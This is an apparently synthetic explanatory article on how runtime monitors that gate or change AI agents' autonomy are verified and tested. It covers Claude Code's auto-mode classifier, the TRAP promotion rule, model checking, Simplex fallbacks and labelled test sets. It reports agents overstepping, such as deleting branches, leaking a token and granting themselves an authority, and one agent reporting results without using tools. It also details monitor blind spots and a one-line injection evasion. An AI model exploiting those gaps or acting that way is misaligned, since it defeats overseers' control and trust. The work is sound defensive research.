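# Testing runtime monitors that regulate the autonomy of AI agents

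## What the monitor decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, sometimes for hours. It reads files, executes commands and sends requests over a network, then uses the results to choose its next step. Some of those steps do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, gives three examples from an internal log. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted a migration against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended.

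Having a person approve each step an agent takes is a slow safeguard, and people who answer prompts all day end up approving nearly all of them. A runtime monitor takes over part of that job. It is a component, separate from the agent, that examines the agent's actions or condition during a run and can let an action through, block it, call for a person, or change how independently the agent may act. Testing whether a given monitor does this well is fairly hard, because a monitor can go wrong in several places and in opposite directions.

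### The parts of a monitor

A monitor may observe a single proposed command, the history of the session, or a running estimate of the agent's reliability. It judges what it observes using a method such as fixed rules, a numerical score or a second language model. A transition rule then uses these judgements to determine when the agent gains, keeps or loses independence. An enforcement mechanism makes that outcome binding on the agent. When the monitor withdraws autonomy, the system moves to a safer fallback state, such as manual approval, a pause or the end of the run.

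*Assured autonomy* (2025), which takes an operations research approach, describes monitoring as a loop of signal, trigger and action. It names three fallbacks: the system can narrow its set of available actions, return to conservative policies, or defer to a person. Its signals include precursors of near misses and the number of times the system has hit a constraint. Such signals are useful because they can change before anything goes badly wrong.

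Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, separates advice from control: an instruction in a project file influences what the agent attempts, while a permission rule governs what the product lets it do. Only the permission rule counts as enforcement. However good a monitor's judgement is, it cannot stop a command that runs before the verdict arrives, or runs because no verdict arrived. Engineers call a monitor fail-closed when a missing, late or unknown check blocks the action.

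### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level is one of several ordered settings that determine which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

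An *operator* does the planning, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A *consultant* cannot take over, but the agent asks for direction as it works, and the user can pause it and request changes. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past alone, such as a login page or a missing key, or when a consequential action needs approval. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

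Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment the same throughout because they treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised all day, with high autonomy but little ability to do harm. An autonomy level therefore specifies how much a person takes part, but not how much harm the agent can do or whether the person's involvement is effective. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how to keep an approver from rubber-stamping requests, and a monitor that falls back on manual approval has the same problem.

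Some monitors act as gates, which rule on single actions without changing the agent's autonomy level. Others judge the agent's condition over time and raise or lower that level. A product can do both. Testers can check a gate one action at a time, but they need a whole run to see how a rule that changes levels behaves.

### A gate in detail: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's permission modes are a series of increasing autonomy levels. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one runs without asking: only reads in Manual mode; reads and file edits in the next mode; everything, with background checks, in auto mode; and nearly everything, unchecked, in the mode that bypasses permissions. Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on one business plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic then made it the starting mode for new sessions on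 most subscription plans from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

In auto mode, an action the agent proposes goes through a series of checks in a fixed order until one of them decides the outcome.

The first tier is an allowlist of built-in tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads, text search and code navigation, plus whatever the user has chosen to allow. Users can also write "deny" rules, which block an action, and "ask" rules, which force a prompt. According to Soldani, who checked his account against the product's documentation in November 2026, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command for a cloud provider but allows one harmless listing command, the listing command is therefore still blocked. When a session enters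 auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the later checks.

The second tier covers edits to files inside the project directory, which also go through without a further check. Anthropic reasons that the user can review them through version control. Protected paths are an exception. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product documentation as it stood in late November 2026, these include the repository's metadata, shell start-up scripts and Claude Code's own configuration. A write to a protected path normally goes on to the third tier even if an allow rule matches it.

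The third tier is a classifier, a second language model that judges everything the earlier tiers leave over: shell commands, web requests, external tools, the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the task), and file operations outside the project. In the first of two stages, the model answers with one word, block or allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it answers allow, the action runs. If it answers block, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that were flagged. Because the second stage sees only flagged actions, it can correct false alarms but cannot catch what the first stage missed, and it adds a miss if it releases an action that should have been blocked.

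In Anthropic's original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which is an unusual choice. Claude Code removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, because a web page or file can contain planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). Without those results, the classifier may be unable to tell where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

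Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it had less information about what the user wanted and blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. According to the November documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instruction file and no longer receives read-only lookups. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs its own check and gives the classifier the state of the repository. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and attaches a warning for the agent.

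The classifier's instructions contain block rules, exceptions to them, and a procedure for deciding what the user has authorised. The classifier is told to interpret authorisation narrowly, so anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches does not cover a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. Permission to force-push does not lift the block unless the user names the branch.

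When an action is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code falls back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The specification has changed for sessions with no user present. The original design ended the process, but under the November documentation the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

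Auto mode is fail-closed for single actions: if the classifier returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. But if the classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work, the parent agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work first. Soldani judges that auto mode is neither a sandbox nor a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

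### Monitors that change the level

Auto mode's transition rule consists of two counters and a prompt. Several recent designs use much more elaborate rules. Weber and Taneja (2026) observe in *The Digital Apprentice* that taxonomies describe levels of autonomy but don't specify what moves an agent between them. In their scheme, an agent has a separate level for each skill. The level rises when people correct the agent's output less often than they did three evaluation windows earlier, the correction rate is below a ceiling, a quality score passes (if a validated one exists), and a person signs off. The level falls automatically once corrections exceed a threshold or the inputs drift too far from familiar ones.

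Several of these proposals make promotion slow and demotion quick. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends waiting three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions, and demotes immediately after a critical error. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) limits the damage from a demotion by applying it to one category of network incident at a time. *Soei* (2026) would demote a coding agent when repeated tests or production data show that a measure has passed its limit, for example after a model upgrade. Most of these rules exist only as designs. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured output quality but did not use the promotion rule.

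A policy with the acronym TRAP is specified closely enough to follow by hand. In it, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, keep the estimate of an agent's condition apart from the decision about its authority. At each interval the policy computes a readiness score from three estimates between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

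Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the readiness score into six levels, from 0 to 5. If readiness has dropped by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the transition rule immediately lowers the level to the one that the new score maps to, unless the current level is already lower. Otherwise, if readiness stays at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the current level for three consecutive intervals, the level rises by one. In all other cases, the level does not change.

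Suppose an agent has a readiness of 0.72, which is level 4. If its readiness suddenly falls to 0.45, it drops to level 2 in the same interval. If readiness then jumps back to 0.72, the agent needs three intervals to regain level 3 and three more to regain level 4, a deliberate lag. The weights and cut-offs are design choices that were not calibrated on data. The levels carry no concrete permissions, so whoever deploys such a policy has to supply them.

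### The errors

A gate can err by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Papers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

The probability that a blocked action is dangerous depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor might check 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The two rates are Anthropic's early figures for auto mode, used here only for the arithmetic, and the 10 in 10,000 is invented.

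| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 48 | about 9,952 | 10,000 |

About 8 of some 48 blocks are correct, or one in six, and about 2 dangerous actions get through. Most blocks are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is low, because there are 999 harmless actions for each dangerous one. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about two thirds of the same monitor's blocks would be correct, but 17 dangerous actions would get through. If only one were dangerous, about one block in fifty would be correct. Error rates from a test set with many attacks are therefore, on their own, a poor guide to what a user will experience.

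How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once. If every block were sent to a person instead, the same 40 false alarms would lead that person to expect most blocks to be mistaken.

False alarms probably do not occur at random. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, in which case it will block the same legitimate command every time the agent tries it. The counter that trips after three blocks in a row is meant to stop an agent that keeps pushing at a boundary, but it may often trip because the monitor keeps making the same mistake. If false alarms did occur at random, at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would almost never happen, and reaching a total of twenty would take around 5,000 harmless actions.

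A rule that moves an agent between autonomy levels can get the timing wrong. It can leave autonomy in place too long after the agent's condition has worsened, which Shihab and colleagues measure by counting the intervals in which the level is higher than the agent's current readiness justifies. It can also grant a level too early if it relies on a low correction rate, which Weber and Taneja note may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

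A rule can also withdraw autonomy needlessly or restore it too late. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes an extreme case, a governor that can only tighten its controls. It can never loosen them by mistake, but it also can't correct a mistaken restriction, so an operator has to step in. Over-restriction is often the safe error for a single action. Over months this is less clear, because users may respond to constant prompts by switching the monitor off. Claude Code's users, for example, could do this with a flag that disables all permission checks.

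### Following the rule, and having the right rule

Engineers verify a monitor by checking whether it follows its specification, and validate it by checking whether that specification is right for the monitor's purpose.

TRAP shows that a monitor can meet its specification and still leave an agent with too much autonomy. If readiness falls from 0.72 to 0.12 in ten equal steps of 0.06, no single step exceeds 0.10, so the branch that lowers the level never runs. The agent is still at level 4 when its score maps to level 0. Shihab and colleagues derive this consequence from the rule itself. When they spread a simulated breakdown over 5 to 20 intervals, the policy kept authority above what readiness supported for most of the 20 intervals they examined. The code would pass every test against its specification, so finding the fault requires asking whether agents sometimes get worse gradually.

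Auto mode has examples of both kinds of failure. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. Its instructions forbid that, so these are failures to follow the specification. A harmful edit to an ordinary source file inside the project passes unchecked because the second tier allows such edits, and whether that tier should allow them is a question of validation. Verification tests also have to be updated when the specification changes. The original design ended a run without a user after the third consecutive block, and a test that expects this would now fail on a product that works as documented.

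The kinds of evidence roughly follow these divisions. Proofs and exhaustive model checks suit the parts of a monitor that are ordinary logic, such as the order of the tiers, the block counters or TRAP's three branches. A classifier specified by a page of English can't be proved correct, so testers run it on actions that people have labelled dangerous or harmless and count the errors. Those labels already reflect someone's view of what the specification should be. Finding errors of duration requires whole runs, which simulation with injected failures can provide. Coverage measurements show which actions reach the monitor. Regression tests repeat old checks after each change, and planted faults show whether those checks can detect errors. For validation, the most direct evidence comes from controlled studies of human reviewers and from observation in use. Studies of reviewers are relevant because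 manual approval is both the usual fallback and what the monitor replaces, while observation in use covers a mix of situations that nobody chose in advance.

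## Proofs and model checks of the monitor's rules

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases someone tried, a proof covers every case its model allows, including sequences of events nobody thought of, as long as its assumptions hold in the real system. But there are some rules that no monitor can enforce, however well engineers build it.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can observe only the run so far. That is enough to check a rule like "never delete a production database", because any violation happens at a particular step and can be detected from the run up to that step. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) explains that a monitor can detect every violation of a safety property after finitely many observations.

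By contrast, a finite run can confirm the rule "the agent eventually finishes the task" but cannot refute it, because the agent might still finish at the next step. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute "the agent eventually answers every request", because an overdue answer may still come and so may another request. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives a similar example, an event that must occur infinitely often. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), therefore give monitors three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The verdict for a safety rule is normally inconclusive, since a run that has followed the rule so far can still break it.

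Adding a deadline usually solves the problem. "The agent finishes within two hours" is a safety property, because any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) treats traffic laws this way. When the light turns green and the road is clear, a counter starts counting down from 100 control cycles (ten seconds). The monitor records a violation if the counter runs out before the car moves.

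A monitor needs more power to prevent a violation than to detect one. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider: a monitor can enforce safety properties but no others if it watches a program, has no information about what the program might do next, and can only end the run. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert new ones, which lets them enforce some rules about what must eventually happen.

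Another limit is that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes (*Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, 2026). An agent's monitor can hold back an outgoing request, but it can't stop what a remote server does once the request arrives.

Most claims about error rates can't be proved this way. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, the usual logic for monitors can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but not a ceiling on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window, because it can't count and average. Richer languages can state such a ceiling, but testers still have to measure whether a classifier stays below it.

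### Switching while the fallback still works

A monitor can prevent harm from a single action by blocking it. When the harm develops over many steps, the monitor has to hand control to a fallback while the fallback can still prevent it. Control engineers have a standard pattern for this, the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller simple enough to verify, and a switch between them.

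*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states, admissible and recoverable. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety limits. It is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over and keep the system within the recoverable set from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

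The switch therefore has to act before the system leaves the recoverable set. A common method is to keep a margin from its edge equal to the fastest possible rate of change times the length of one time step. If reaching a verdict and handing over also take time, the margin must cover those delays too:

switch when distance to the edge ≤ maximum rate × (check interval + detection time + reaction time)

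Suppose an agent can delete up to 50 files a second and the backup system can restore at most 1,000. The monitor checks every 5 seconds, takes 2 seconds to reach a verdict and needs 1 more second to suspend the agent. The margin is 50 × (5 + 2 + 1) = 400 files, so the monitor must act at the first check that finds 600 or more deletions. If a check finds 599, the next one finds up to 849, and the monitor suspends the agent after at most 999 deletions. A limit of 900 would allow up to 1,299.

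In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the trusted controller keeps control for a minimum time so that the system is stable before control switches back. TRAP waits three intervals before each promotion for a similar purpose.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the switch and the fallback both execute correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. Engineers also have to know where the recoverable set ends, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the constraint on any safe switching rule.

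Engineers can use physics to predict much of what an aircraft's fallback will do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system for avoiding collisions with the ground whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Language-model agents rarely have a fallback that is so well understood. They usually fall back to a pause, and a pause halfway through a database migration leaves the database half migrated. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the monitor must allow or block it before the agent acts. A Simplex argument for an agent would have to begin with evidence of what its fallback can undo.

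### A three-level monitor, checked in full

An example monitor has three autonomy levels. At level 0 the agent can only read, at level 1 it asks before each file edit, and at level 2 it edits freely. At levels 1 and 2 it may also take destructive actions, but only under the rule "no destructive action without a current approval". A person can give approvals only at these two levels. An approval stays current until it expires or the monitor demotes the agent, and demotion always goes straight to level 0.

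Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. It has become the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). If exactly one event happens at each step, the rule is:

G ( destroy → Y ( ¬(expire ∨ demote) S approve ) )

G means "at every step", Y "at the previous step", and S "since". The formula means that a destructive action may run only if a person gave approval at an earlier step and no expiry or demotion has occurred since. Language models can help translate English into such formulas. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that building the monitor from the formula and enforcing it should stay formal, because a model's translation may contain subtle mistakes.

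The monitor must store its level and whether the approval is absent, current or stale, which makes nine combinations. Starting from level 0 without an approval, the monitor can reach only seven of them, because demotion cancels approvals. The table gives the result of every event in every reachable state, with a dash where nothing changes.

| State | promote | demote | approve | expire | destructive request |
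|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 1, none | – | – | – | blocked |
| 1, none | 2, none | 0, none | 1, current | – | blocked |
| 1, current | 2, current | 0, none | – | 1, stale | runs |
| 1, stale | 2, stale | 0, none | 1, current | – | blocked |
| 2, none | – | 0, none | 2, current | – | blocked |
| 2, current | – | 0, none | – | 2, stale | runs |
| 2, stale | – | 0, none | 2, current | – | blocked |

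A model checker builds this table automatically. It starts in the first state, tries all five events, adds any new states to its list, and does the same for each state on the list until no new ones appear. Then it checks every entry against the rule. Destructive requests run in only two states, and the approval is current in both, so the rule holds. This proves the rule for runs of any length, because every run is a path through these seven states.

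Now suppose a programmer drops the staleness check, so that the gate asks only whether an approval is on record. Destructive requests now also run in the two stale states, and the model checker returns the shortest path to a violation:

1. The monitor promotes the agent to level 1.
2. A person approves a destructive action.
3. The approval expires.
4. The agent requests the action, and it runs.

The two most obvious tests would miss this fault, because the monitor still blocks a request that has no approval and still allows one made straight after an approval. Only a test that waits between the approval and the request would find it.

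The proof has three gaps. A gate that blocked everything would satisfy the same formula, so the specification also needs to require that a request with a current approval runs. The formula also doesn't tie an approval to a particular action, so permission to delete one branch would cover another. Finally, the model treats the check and the action as a single step. If they are separate steps in the real program, an approval can expire between them. When the model separates them too, the model checker finds a violation even with the staleness check in place: promote, approve, check, expire, run.

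Checking larger models soon takes a lot of computation. If the monitor recorded a current approval's age in ten one-minute steps, the seven states would become 25, which is still easy to check. But twenty of the seven-state monitors running side by side have 7²⁰ joint states, about 80 quadrillion. If the monitors share nothing, engineers can avoid this by checking just one. That would not be valid if a parent agent and its subagents could use the same approval.

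### Agreement between independent engines

A model check covers a model of the monitor, and the running program may differ from that model. Testers can look for differences by giving the same rule and events to separately written programs and comparing their verdicts.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, checked the rules for an incident-response agent that diagnoses faults, repairs them and sends reports. A repair needs an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint, a saved state to return to, within the last three. A report must not contain a secret. Ferrando ran Reelay, an existing temporal-logic monitor, and an independent evaluator written in Python on every sequence of up to four events from a set of six. The two programs gave the same verdicts on all 1,554 sequences, 5,910 verdicts in total. Four steps are too few for an approval to expire, so Ferrando added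 35 cases with approvals up to eight steps old and checkpoints up to five steps old. In these cases, Reelay allowed the repair exactly when both were recent enough.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, compared their monitor with MonPoly, an engine for temporal rules that can refer to particular objects and set time limits. The monitored agent plans medical evacuations. One rule allows a casualty's record to go to a partner only with an authority for that casualty and that partner, and another requires an urgent flight to launch within an hour. Over 18 scripted runs with 32 time points, both programs reported violations at the same six points. A third engine, DejaVu, found five. It missed the late launch because its basic form doesn't support time limits.

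Two of the six formulas never fired, because no scripted attack left out a clearance or a launch authority. For those two, the engines' agreement shows only that they raise no false alarms. The comparison also covered only the temporal rules. The parts that check locations and read free text ran only on the researchers' own code.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, replaying 483 recorded attack chains from the STAC benchmark. In these chains, each call looks harmless but the sequence causes harm. The paper's own monitor and three others, MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon, all flagged the same 347 chains (71.8%). VeriMon's core has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so the 136 misses are very unlikely to be engine errors. Either the rules don't cover those chains or the recorded events lack the information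 the rules need.

All these engines depend on an earlier step that turns raw tool calls into events such as "approval" or "payment". Neither agreement between the engines nor a proof that one is correct can reveal a mistake in that step. The same researchers found two such mistakes when they replayed AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Their conversion program recognised approvals by text patterns, and one pattern, "ack", also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. The program also mistook some read-only lookups for approvals or payments. Correcting both mistakes raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

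### Several monitors on one agent

No single formalism suits every rule. Rules about earlier events, such as who approved what, need a temporal monitor, while a content filter is better for rules about what a report says. Ferrando combined the temporal monitor Reelay with a small program that checks a report's destination and looks for a secret string. The test used seven scripted workflows containing 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. Without a monitor, all six unsafe actions ran. Each monitor alone let through a different two, while both together stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe actions. The cases are few and Ferrando designed them to show where the two monitors differ, so the results don't estimate how often the monitors would miss unsafe actions in use.

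The evacuation monitor has three parts, which cover place, time and text. Each part alone let seven of nine scripted attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped eight attacks and referred the ninth to a person. A stricter setting stopped the ninth too. In 400 simulated missions with a planner that ignored the release rules, the full monitor reduced the share of missions with violations from 77% to zero. Deliveries fell from 100% to 85%, because the planner could not reach a permitted destination in the other 15% of missions.

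Ferrando also proves when such a gate prevents every violation of a safety rule. There are four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the gate.
- The gate decides on and releases one action at a time, so it judges each action against what has really happened.
- The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The proof is a short induction. A run with no actions yet is safe, a blocked action leaves the run unchanged, and a released action keeps it safe. The second condition rules out the gap between check and action in the three-level example. The fourth condition requires the gate to be fail-closed.

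Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects because a monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation will reject every later request, including valid ones. Clearing the monitor's memory after each block doesn't solve this, since it may also erase an approval or revocation that still applies.

### Predicting an unsafe state

The monitors above act only once the agent has proposed a forbidden action. ProbGuard is meant to act earlier, using a model of how the agent usually behaves. Wang and Wei first reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state.

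ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. In a kitchen example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to a state with the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 16.85%. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker uses the chain to compute the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

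Wang and Wei tested the household version on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of outcomes were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes to 2.60% but also cut completion to 10.42%. Much of the added safety therefore came from the agent doing very little. A warning at the same threshold gave a better balance, with 14.07% unsafe outcomes and 47.74% completion.

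They also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a simulated driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned of the violation in all seven scenarios they examined. How useful the warnings were depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate on safe runs | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 23.02 s |
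| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 38.66 s |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, came from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting without false alarms, one warning arrived a hundredth of a second before the violation, too late to act on.

ProbGuard can in principle guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its estimates are within 0.1 of the true probability. This would take between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs per model for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Wang and Wei used 30, which they present as a test of practical usefulness with little data. Their experiments therefore support ProbGuard as a heuristic, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested. Even a full sample would leave the Markov assumption untested. If two robots are in the same recorded state but one has just been ordered to leave the house, the chain still assigns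 both the same risk.

### Whether "approved" is true

The main objection to this work is that a proof takes its inputs as given. The three-level monitor is correct for any sequence of events, even one in which the agent itself issues the "approve" event. Something similar happened with the evacuation monitor. The agent had the tools that grant authority, so it granted itself a release authority, and the temporal monitor accepted it. The researchers also found three tools that could place a record somewhere without passing the location check, which violates Ferrando's first condition.

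Inputs that require judgement are harder still. Barke and Murali (2026) note in *Agents as Software* that a fallible model may decide whether a predicate such as "rotten" holds. They also show that the same run can produce either of two event logs. If an agent lends a resource to a subagent, the log may record the release before the subagent starts or after it finishes. If the rule is that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between, the first log passes and the second fails.

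The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so in the replay the rule "no risky action without approval" flagged every risky action. A keyword filter would have given the same results. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. Rules that checked the source of a value, such as a payee, were better at distinguishing attacks from normal work. But an attacker could evade the simple version of that check with one planted line of text, in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the specific lookup that produced it prevented this evasion without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

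A proof still narrows what testers have to look for. If the three-level monitor's logic is correct and every action passes through it, an unapproved destructive action can run only if the system fails to recognise it as destructive or wrongly records a current approval. The miss rate is then at most the sum of those two error rates. If the first is 3% and the second 1%, no more than 4% of such actions get through. Testers can measure each rate separately and don't need to search through every order of promotions, expiries and demotions.

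This helps most when the inputs are simple records. After the forged approval, Kekatos, Nikou and their colleagues made the system record who issued each authority and ignore any that came from the agent. The record also needs to identify what each approval is for. In Ferrando's tests, when the monitor no longer tracked which incident an approval belonged to, an approval for one incident let through a report on another.

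The reply is weaker for a monitor like Claude Code's auto mode, where a single classifier judges both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user consented to it. Even if engineers proved all the rules around the classifier correct, nearly all the uncertainty would still lie in the classifier's judgement.

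## Tests on labelled agent actions

When a monitor relies on a classifier, testers usually count the classifier's errors. They collect agent actions, label each one acceptable or dangerous, run the monitor on them and compare its output with the labels. Naihin and colleagues did this as early as 2023 for a monitor on AutoGPT, an open-source agent.

Testers can replay recorded actions to the monitor, or let an agent work on test tasks with the monitor switched on. A replay tests every monitor on the same actions. In a live run, a block changes what the agent tries next, so two monitors soon receive different actions. The agent can also retry a blocked action several times, and each retry counts separately.

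### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from ordinary use. Anthropic built its set of real dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains only dangers that somebody noticed. Claude Code's users were accepting 93% of permission prompts at the time, so they probably approved some dangerous actions that nobody flagged. If the classifier misses the same subtle cases that people do, the measured miss rate is too low.

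People can also label recorded runs, and testers usually report how often the labellers agreed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that labellers can agree and still be wrong. Three annotators labelled 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect, and were unanimous on 91. Gurram also wrote a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned and checks the agent's calls and answer against it. The program could check 85 of the runs, and its label differed from the annotators' majority label on 18. A single adjudicator reviewed those 18 using the recomputed tool results, which supported the program's label in 16 cases and were ambiguous in two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct answer,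 so they tended to make the same mistakes.

A language model can label thousands of actions cheaply, but its labels depend on which model testers use and how they prompt it. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge model and prompt on the same 100 runs. Agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fixed rules are more consistent, but any error in them affects every case they apply to. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the rules supplied with SABER, a benchmark for coding agents. The rules had counted checking a script's syntax as running the script, and deleting two single files as mass deletion. Correcting such errors lowered the measured rate of harmful outcomes for every system in their comparison. Their own system had the lowest rate under both the original and the corrected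 rules, and it also had the largest proportional drop, from 9.0% to 6.7%.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by planting the danger themselves. For a second benchmark, Wu and colleagues made pairs of small software projects. In one project of each pair, a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. In the other, the *safe twin*, the tool is harmless, but the request, the command and all other files are the same. The testers therefore know the right label before the run starts. But such a benchmark contains only dangers that its designers thought of.

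### Auto mode on three test sets

In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for auto mode's two-stage classifier on three sets of agent actions. The first set, used to measure false alarms, contains 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contains 52 real overeager actions that people had refused or flagged. The third contains 1,000 synthetic examples of data leaks, such as web requests carrying sensitive data or code pushed to an untrusted repository, and many of these are disguised.

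| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Assuming nearly all of the 10,000 tool calls were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850, and the second released about 810 of those. The second stage also released 39 of the 982 data leaks that reached it (4%) and roughly one in nine of the real overeager actions.

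Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are dangerous, it lets through about 100 more.

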